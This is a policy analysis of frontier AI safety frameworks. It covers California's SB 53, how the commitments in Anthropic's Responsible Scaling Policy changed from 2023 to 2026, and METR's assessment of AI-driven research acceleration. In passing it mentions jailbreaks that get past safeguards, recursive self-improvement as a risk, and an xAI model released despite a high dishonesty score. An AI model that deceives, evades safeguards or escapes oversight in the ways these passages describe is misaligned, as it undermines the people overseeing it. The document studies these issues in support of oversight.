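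For the models it covers, SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment. The law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore try to claim that an experimental release is not a deployment, but that would be hard to defend if the release went to millions of ordinary users.

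### Why enforcement can reward vague drafting

SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves. A company that promises less, or promises it less clearly, has less to violate, so stronger penalties can give companies more reason to make their commitments weak or vague.

Suppose keeping a promise would delay a release and cost the company $50 million. If it breaks an exact promise, there is a 90% chance that the regulator can prove it. If the promise is vague, the chance is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentive changes with the penalty:

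| Total penalty | Cheapest choice under an exact promise | Cheapest choice under a vague promise | Saving from vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Break it, expected cost $0.9 million | Break it, expected cost $0.1 million | $0.8 million |
| $200 million | Keep it, cost $50 million | Break it, expected cost $20 million | $30 million |

If the penalty is $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, the company breaks either promise and gains little from vague wording. A $200 million penalty, which could include lost customers and lawsuits, makes the company keep the exact promise but also gives it a $30 million incentive not to write one. Raising the penalty therefore works only if the law also limits how vague the text can be.

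xAI's retreat from numbers is consistent with this incentive, since it came within six months of SB 53 taking effect. It is weak evidence, though. xAI kept the numbers in December 2025, when it already knew the law was coming, and by the following summer its models scored so far below the MASK limit that the limit cost it nothing. The June 2026 framework also borrows much of its language from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI may have been rewriting it to suit European regulators.

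Vagueness harms companies too. OpenAI's ambiguous wording exposed it to a public accusation that clearer text might have prevented. Customers and investors may also prefer a company whose promises they can check, especially if someone compares companies' promises.

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks by grading how fully each met 65 criteria, which they adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

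These scores measure more than specificity, because a framework also loses points for omitting a practice. They are also based on the framework's text, not on what the company does. xAI's limit on dishonesty was about as specific as a threshold can be, but nobody could have learned from the framework alone that the company would release a model with a score of 71.9%.

### What the laws require of the text

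SB 53 does a little to discourage empty frameworks. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they are following their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But it doesn't set a minimum level of precision, and a company that sincerely believes its own reading of an ambiguous sentence would probably qualify for the exception.

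Companies that sign the European code must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and the levels must be "measurable". At least one must be a level the model hasn't reached. xAI refers to such levels in its June 2026 framework but doesn't set them out. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which may therefore have details that the public doesn't.

Requiring a threshold to be measurable doesn't ensure that the measurement is good. A limit of 50% on MASK is measurable, and a model that scores 2% hasn't reached it. Regulators would also need to ask why a company expects its measure to track the harm, and to reject limits so loose that no likely model would reach them.

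Lawmakers could deal with ambiguity separately by borrowing a principle from contract law. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. Under a similar rule for safety frameworks, OpenAI would have had to follow the stricter reading of its text until it published an amendment. Companies could still use words that need judgement, but they would no longer benefit from leaving the meaning unclear.

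## What became of Anthropic's specific commitments, 2023 to 2026

Interpreting ambiguous text against the company that wrote it helps only until the company changes the text. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had replaced it eight times by July 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ends with a list of changes since the first version, with reasons for most of them. Outsiders can use this list to follow individual promises from one version to the next.

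### What Anthropic fixed in 2023 and what replaced it

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its early models. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and ASL-4 was for even more dangerous models. The table shows the main promises Anthropic loosened or dropped.

| Date | Earlier promise | Replacement | Anthropic's reason |
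|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Use tests specified in advance | Make a case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Keep a sixfold safety buffer | Make informal forecasts of future ability | Nobody could yet predict the right buffer |
| October 2024 | Use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities | Match the effort that attackers would probably make | Specific methods become outdated |
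| October 2024 | Test every three months | Test every six months | Teams were rushing |
| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests in advance | Reconsider every threshold when safeguards are upgraded | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Protect models from most insiders | Exclude all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question |
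| February 2026 | List the safeguards for future levels | Recommend that developers make a strong argument for safety | Lists are too rigid |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay only under conditions that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |

Anthropic also added thresholds, which the table leaves out. In 2024 it introduced one for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it introduced one for AI that helps moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes.

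### Tests and safety margins

The sixfold buffer was larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic tested again whenever "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing, had grown fourfold. If a test showed that a model was at least a factor of six below a dangerous ability, the next test would come with at least a factor of 1.5 to spare.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knew how to build a test with a known buffer, because one can't tell from a score how much more training would produce the dangerous ability. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of updates that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions.

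The log lists three other lapses in the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones it thought better, without amending the policy. Some of its tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

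Testing late was the easiest lapse to detect and probably the least dangerous. A company could spend the full 1% of compute and still leave out step-by-step reasoning, which could make a model look much weaker than it is. The replacement for the compute requirement, a duty to match the effort attackers would probably make, tracks the harm more closely but is much harder for an outsider to check, because nobody can look up how hard an attacker would try.

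Anthropic dropped the buffer and doubled the time between tests. It said the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Its reason for dropping the buffer is partly persuasive, but when a company can't measure a margin accurately, the cautious response is to use a larger margin or test more often.

Under the same update, when the evidence was unclear, Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. This requirement is vaguer than a list of tests, but it puts the burden of proof on the company.

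### The first upgrade to stronger safeguards

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it developed a model that needed ASL-3. The deadline mattered because a company that writes its tests after seeing a model can choose ones the model will pass. Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that thresholds for different dangers don't naturally come in groups. That is plausible, since a model might help with weapons long before it could automate research. But Anthropic could have kept a separate deadline for each threshold.

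On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it required protection against an ordinary but skilled engineer who wanted to steal a model. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, than through theft.

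Anthropic activated ASL-3 the same month. The safeguards included tighter security and classifiers, which are AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had no proof that its model was dangerous.

This was the clearest success of the policy's basic promise, and it happened under the vaguer wording of 2024. If the policy had required action only after danger was shown, Anthropic could have waited, because more than nine months later it still lacked convincing evidence that the risk was high. The burden of proof seems to have mattered more here than the precision of the threshold.

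### The pause and its escape clause

The most famous promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its safety work fell behind, was never very explicit. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The opening of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is firmer, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

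There was also an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 rewrite by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the AI policy research institute GovAI, compares its wordings in a footnote. The original exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

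That was a large change, because a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe would be extraordinary, whereas a competitor with weaker safeguards is quite likely in a race between several companies. From October 2024, the promise to pause already depended on what competitors did, although readers had to study the exception to notice.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the implied promise. Anthropic committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but it turned stronger measures, such as security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay development or deployment if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it has built or is about to build. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it promises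 to delay until its own precautions are as good.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, but it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. As a result, uncertainty about competitors now means Anthropic has no duty to delay, whereas in May 2025 uncertainty about the danger led it to add safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether competitors have strengthened their safeguards or whether it has a clear lead.

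The four updates between April and July 2026 were smaller. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), describes in unusual detail how the promises worked inside the company.

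Karnofsky thinks specific goals sometimes worked well. Anthropic had publicly committed to making its models hard to jailbreak for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and researchers developed better classifiers largely because of the pressure this created. Other staff had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get partners who sold the models to use the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it, though he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

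Publishing a report on the safeguards had a similar effect. When somebody proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

The security goal worked less well because staff read it in two incompatible ways. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. Karnofsky thinks the goal was unrealistic in the time available on the first reading, and that Anthropic probably met it on the second without needing some of the controls it built.

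One of those controls limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that concentrating on preventing model theft drew effort away from many duller improvements to general security. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of jobs with several tasks predicts this kind of distortion.

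His strongest argument is that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's findings. If Anthropic had concluded that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have needed safeguards that he thinks no company could build in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

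That pressure can lead to understated risks, as with the German banks that underestimated defaults when their capital depended on the estimates. Independent assessors would reduce the pressure while keeping the consequence, but Anthropic had hardly any experience using them.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone", in which a company can't show that the risk is low but can't convince anyone else that it is high. In its 2023 introduction to these policies, METR imagined that a company facing reckless competitors might carry on while openly warning that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that most people would dismiss such a warning as alarmist. The evidence from the May 2025 activation supports his view that the grey zone is wide, since even a well-funded randomised trial hadn't settled how high the risk was. It doesn't show how governments would react to a pause, because no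 company had tried one.

He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and still worth achieving if circumstances change. He suggests that a runner trying to beat a personal record will go faster than one trying to beat the world record. Anthropic now publishes such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public goals, not hard commitments.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026. The comparison with outsiders makes this a better criterion than a promise to "improve testing". But Anthropic chose the goal, had moderate confidence of achieving it,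 and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. Meeting goals on time could mean that the goals motivated people or that they were easy, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

### What the critics replied

Many people objected in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way ropes bound Odysseus to the mast. Another said people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of such a promise.

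The critics have the stronger argument. A company gains trust, staff and political influence from a promise when people believe it, whether or not they read the exceptions. If it benefits from the stronger reading for two years and then relies on the weaker one, people will reasonably trust its next promise less. The rewrite has this drawback even if the new policy is better in every other way.

A second complaint was that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a condition if it can change that condition at any time. One participant answered that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. The critic replied that the text left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

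Karnofsky answers that changing the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. Such a delay gives a promise some force, because the company has to keep the promise in the meantime. But smaller amendments can be much quicker, and Anthropic narrowed the insider standard six weeks after its previous update. Changing a definition can matter as much as changing the main promise. Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting a trust that elects some of the board's members, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

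Critics also feared that flexibility would make it easier for the company to talk itself into carrying on. Karnofsky grants that this worry is fair "as far as it goes", but answers that rigid promises can force a company to do things that don't help. The experiments on self-serving interpretation support the critics on this point. Removing the automatic pause removes a reason to underestimate a model's abilities, but it also gives the people deciding how to respond to those abilities more room to favour the company.

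Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, because he works for Anthropic and, as one commenter pointed out, his family stood to gain from its stock market listing. This conflict is no reason to dismiss his account, much of which is unflattering to the company, but outsiders can't check most of it.

Another commenter noticed that the European code of practice contains something close to the promise Anthropic had dropped. A company that signs the code agrees to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so deleting the promise from its voluntary policy doesn't release it from the code. But the company still makes the initial judgement about what is acceptable, so the commitment in the code is no more precise than the one Anthropic dropped.

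### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that admitting high risk in a report would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without copying Anthropic's new reports and goals.

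They were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause likely. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the risk from everyone else's. They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a promise the company won't keep.

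Their list leaves out some intermediate choices that they raise elsewhere in the same article. Even if Anthropic couldn't promise to stop indefinitely, it could have made smaller, precise commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Both would be easy to check.

### Three explanations

Anthropic could have changed its commitments because the criteria were wrong, because keeping them would have burdened Anthropic but not its competitors, or because it lacked the will to keep them. Wrong criteria need better drafting, an uneven burden needs a law that applies to everyone, and a lack of will needs someone outside the company to control amendments.

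The best explanation for the October 2024 changes is that the old criteria were wrong. Nobody could measure the sixfold buffer, and a fixed percentage of compute was a poor proxy for thorough testing. Competition is a weak explanation, because Anthropic would have lost little of its lead by following the old testing rules. The company also gave reasons specific enough for other researchers to dispute. But a wrong number can be too strict or too lenient, so error alone doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced its numbers with much looser requirements.

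Anthropic's changes in February 2026 are consistent with concern about a burden its competitors didn't share. It kept the safeguards it already had and stopped promising those it thought it could achieve only by falling behind competitors. It had made much the same point in an exception dating from 2024. However, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careless companies overtake a careful one that stops, hadn't yet arisen. The record therefore shows that Anthropic expected a disadvantage, but not how large it would have been. Competition also doesn't explain why the company stopped defining tests in advance, which mostly takes staff time, or why it passed over the less demanding promises that Williams and Freund suggest.

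The main evidence that Anthropic lacked the will to keep its commitments is the timing of its changes. It stopped promising to write the next tests in March 2025 and narrowed the insider standard in May, just before it needed ASL-3. It dropped its commitment to pause when its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. A company trying to avoid its promises would have acted at about these times, but so would an honest one, since people usually discover what is wrong with a plan when they have to carry it out.

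The insider standard shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Anthropic's stated reason was that theft by skilled staff mattered little for the risks in question. Karnofsky adds that preventing it in the time available would have been unrealistic. Both may be true, but the list of changes gives only the first reason, so an outsider reading it in 2025 couldn't have known about the second.

Some evidence counts against weak will as the explanation for the rewrite. Anthropic adopted expensive safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger, published its own lapses and kept its existing protections in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with doing some good things at substantial cost but still considers its safety culture inadequate. California's SB 53 probably did not prompt the rewrite either, since Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite seven months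 before the state passed the law.

Such records would be more informative if a company could loosen a safeguard only for models it began training after publishing the change. The company could then not escape a promise for the model that had made the promise inconvenient, although it would also have to keep a bad criterion for one more model before correcting it.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic took voluntary steps to slow down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had also stopped the general release of new frontier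 models until its classifiers against misuse improved. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

Amodei said the delay would give the company time to protect the next model against theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He still called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

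The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without a rule that forces it to. It also counts against the idea that competition rules out every unilateral pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Investors didn't seem to object. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, although rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had other causes.

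Outsiders can check whether 14 days have passed, but other parts of this announcement are much harder to check. The delay will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, and releases will resume when its classifiers have improved, but Constantin and Nolan report no measure of how much improvement is enough. Anthropic could declare success in January or keep waiting, and no outsider could show that it had broken its commitment.

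The old policy implied a pause until the safeguards were ready, which Karnofsky thought could take years. He also expected some competitors to treat any pause as an opportunity. Version 3 removed the general duty to pause and left only the narrow promises that depend on competitors. The events of November suggest that Anthropic could have promised something in between, such as a fixed delay of several weeks whenever it can't show that a model is below a threshold. That might be too short to finish the safeguards, but it would give outsiders time to examine the evidence. The company would also know in advance how much time it would lose, so it would have less reason to avoid the finding that triggers the delay.

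## Defining a threshold for automated AI research

A delay that begins when a company can't show that its model is below a threshold works only if people can tell where the threshold is. Anthropic has had particular trouble with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models that help build better models could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone can prepare safeguards. The company has rewritten this threshold several times since 2024, and in November 2026 it said it had met the latest version.

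### A junior researcher and a doubled pace

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. This is easy to picture, because a company knows what its junior staff do. But a model that did 95% of the job would not reach this level, even if it let the whole team work much faster. A model could also do the entire job without speeding up the company, if the company was short of computing power for experiments rather than junior staff.

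The higher level was a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. This is much closer to the feared event, and its baseline is fixed because it lies in the past. However, progress can also speed up because companies spend more money or buy more chips, and the comparison doesn't separate those causes from automation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, gave two new ways to meet the threshold. One, substitution, requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as "within a factor of 5". If those staff cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do the same work for no more than $5 billion.

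The other is acceleration. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" overall capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. This wording accounts for the effect of bigger budgets, but it compares the real pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe.

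### Acceleration that offsets a slowdown

Version 3.4, in July 2026, added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.

Suppose capabilities used to improve 9-fold a year, but the easy ideas run out and unaided progress falls to 3-fold a year. AI tools then double the pace, so capabilities improve 3-fold every six months, which is 9-fold a year again. Anthropic would have met the acceleration test under version 3.1, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but would not meet it under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before.

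Anthropic says that in such a case the slowdown might keep offsetting the help from AI, so there could be a strong argument for expecting a steady trend. It wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The change fits that purpose, and the added comparison is easier to check because the past rate is on record. But the change could also remove a warning. If a temporary chip shortage caused the slowdown, unaided progress would return to 9-fold once the shortage ended, and progress with AI tools could jump to 81-fold.

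Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas the earlier wording required only that it "could lead" to it. Both edits make the threshold harder to meet.

### Why doubling productivity isn't enough

The figure of 81 comes from the policy's example of doubled progress. If developers use three times as much computing each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year. Doubling that progress means making two years' improvement in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 2 × 9 = 18-fold.

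Anthropic warns that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. If computing still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain (81 / 3 = 27). Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company needs three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up their discoveries by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

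speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Each quantity is a multiple of its ordinary level. If computing for experiments stays at that level, tripling the speed requires nine times as much research labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the speed by only √2, or about 1.4. Algorithms would then improve about 4.7-fold in a year and capabilities about 14-fold. That is roughly 1.2 times the ordinary pace, so a company whose researchers had become twice as productive would still be far from the threshold.

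Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, estimates that the required gain in labour is four- to nine-fold. She thinks it has since risen to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. These figures depend heavily on the unproven assumption that labour and computing matter equally. They are close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models.

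Lines of code are easy to count but measure research progress badly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about this figure, one participant said they could try more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before. Anyone inside the company could check a threshold based on lines of code, but engineers could meet it by writing longer programs.

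### Saturated tests and the staff survey

Before 2026, Anthropic relied partly on tests of research tasks. These can show that a weak model is below the threshold, but once models score near the maximum, called saturation, the tests can't distinguish a model that is good at short, tidy tasks from one that could replace a researcher. According to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, one of Anthropic's system cards described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

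The same system card reported heavy users' own estimates of how much the model sped them up, with a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. At least one participant in the discussion didn't believe these estimates, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the median were right, overall progress under the simple model above would be only about 1.2 times its ordinary pace.

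In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

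METR thought the survey had too few participants, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Suppose 15 randomly chosen researchers all say a model can't do their job. With 95% confidence, up to 18% of their colleagues might still disagree. If one of the 15 didn't answer, the figure rises only to 19%, but if that person would have said yes, it rises to about 28%. The miscount was therefore a minor error unless the missing answer would have been a yes, and the small sample was a problem either way.

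The more serious criticism was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A bigger survey about full automation wouldn't have fixed that. The acceleration test in version 3.1, which Anthropic had published by the time of METR's review, directly addresses this possibility.

Only someone with the individual answers could have found the miscount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

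### An estimate of 1.97

By August the question was whether the pace of progress had doubled. In its public risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

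METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

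The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A company that reports only which side of a threshold it is on can make a very close result look like a comfortable margin, even if its statement is accurate. Publishing the estimate and its range would have avoided this.

Version 3.4 had taken effect on 8 July, a week before the date the report covered. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, and nothing shows that it was trying to avoid a finding. But outsiders can't tell whether the July models would have met the April wording, which required only the comparison with progress without AI.

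### METR's November assessment

METR then investigated in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

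METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests of ability. Doubled progress means two years' worth of progress in one year, so METR could check for it by comparing how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

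| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Whether these figures meet the threshold depends on how one reads them. The central estimate is just under 2, and the confidence interval extends well above and well below that. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether to use the central estimate or one end of the interval. A company that had to show it was below the threshold would have failed, because the interval includes 2, but one that had to act only on proof that it had reached the threshold could have waited.

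METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. Under the policy, Anthropic has to compare its progress with the fastest extended period without significant help from AI, which may not be the period METR used, March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra read METR's public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Research includes decisions, such as which experiment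 to run next, that seldom have answers a test can check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help a careless competitor do the same. But the redactions leave the public with a measurement that may not meet the threshold and a conclusion that rests largely on evidence the public can't examine.

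Scores from public models alone would have been weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that those scores could be read as a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Scores from internal models rule out that reading, but outsiders know those scores only through Anthropic and METR.

### A threshold met by expectation

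Anthropic announced its decision in a prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October Anthropic said it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast its work was progressing overall, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

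Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest statement appeared in the prospectus, perhaps partly because investors can sue over a misleading one.

The day before, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the pace of the company's research.

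Letting expectations count is reasonable because test scores show how fast research was going some months ago, when Anthropic was building the models it is now testing. If the company had to wait for a doubling to appear in the scores, its safeguards would always be late.

But an expectation is much harder to check than a score. The policy sets no limit on how far ahead Anthropic may look, so if Anthropic expected progress to double in three years, it could declare the threshold met today or wait until shortly before the doubling. The prospectus doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when Anthropic expects it. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them.

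In November 2026, people could check the different parts of the acceleration test to very different degrees:

| Part of the test | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Progress of released models | Anyone with public test results |
| Progress including internal models | METR; the public saw its estimates |
| How much of the speed-up came from automation | METR; Anthropic redacted the main reasons |
| Forecasts for future models | METR, in part; Anthropic redacted them |
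| Progress if researchers had no AI | Nobody, except by estimating it |

The threshold was therefore still hard for outsiders to check, even though the policy gave an exact number. They could confirm that 81 is 9 squared, but they had to trust Anthropic or METR for almost everything that determined whether progress had doubled. In this case the declaration went against Anthropic's apparent interest, because the company was admitting to investors that its work had become more dangerous. But an equally private forecast could have supported the opposite conclusion, and outsiders could not have tested it any better.

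### What the declaration changed

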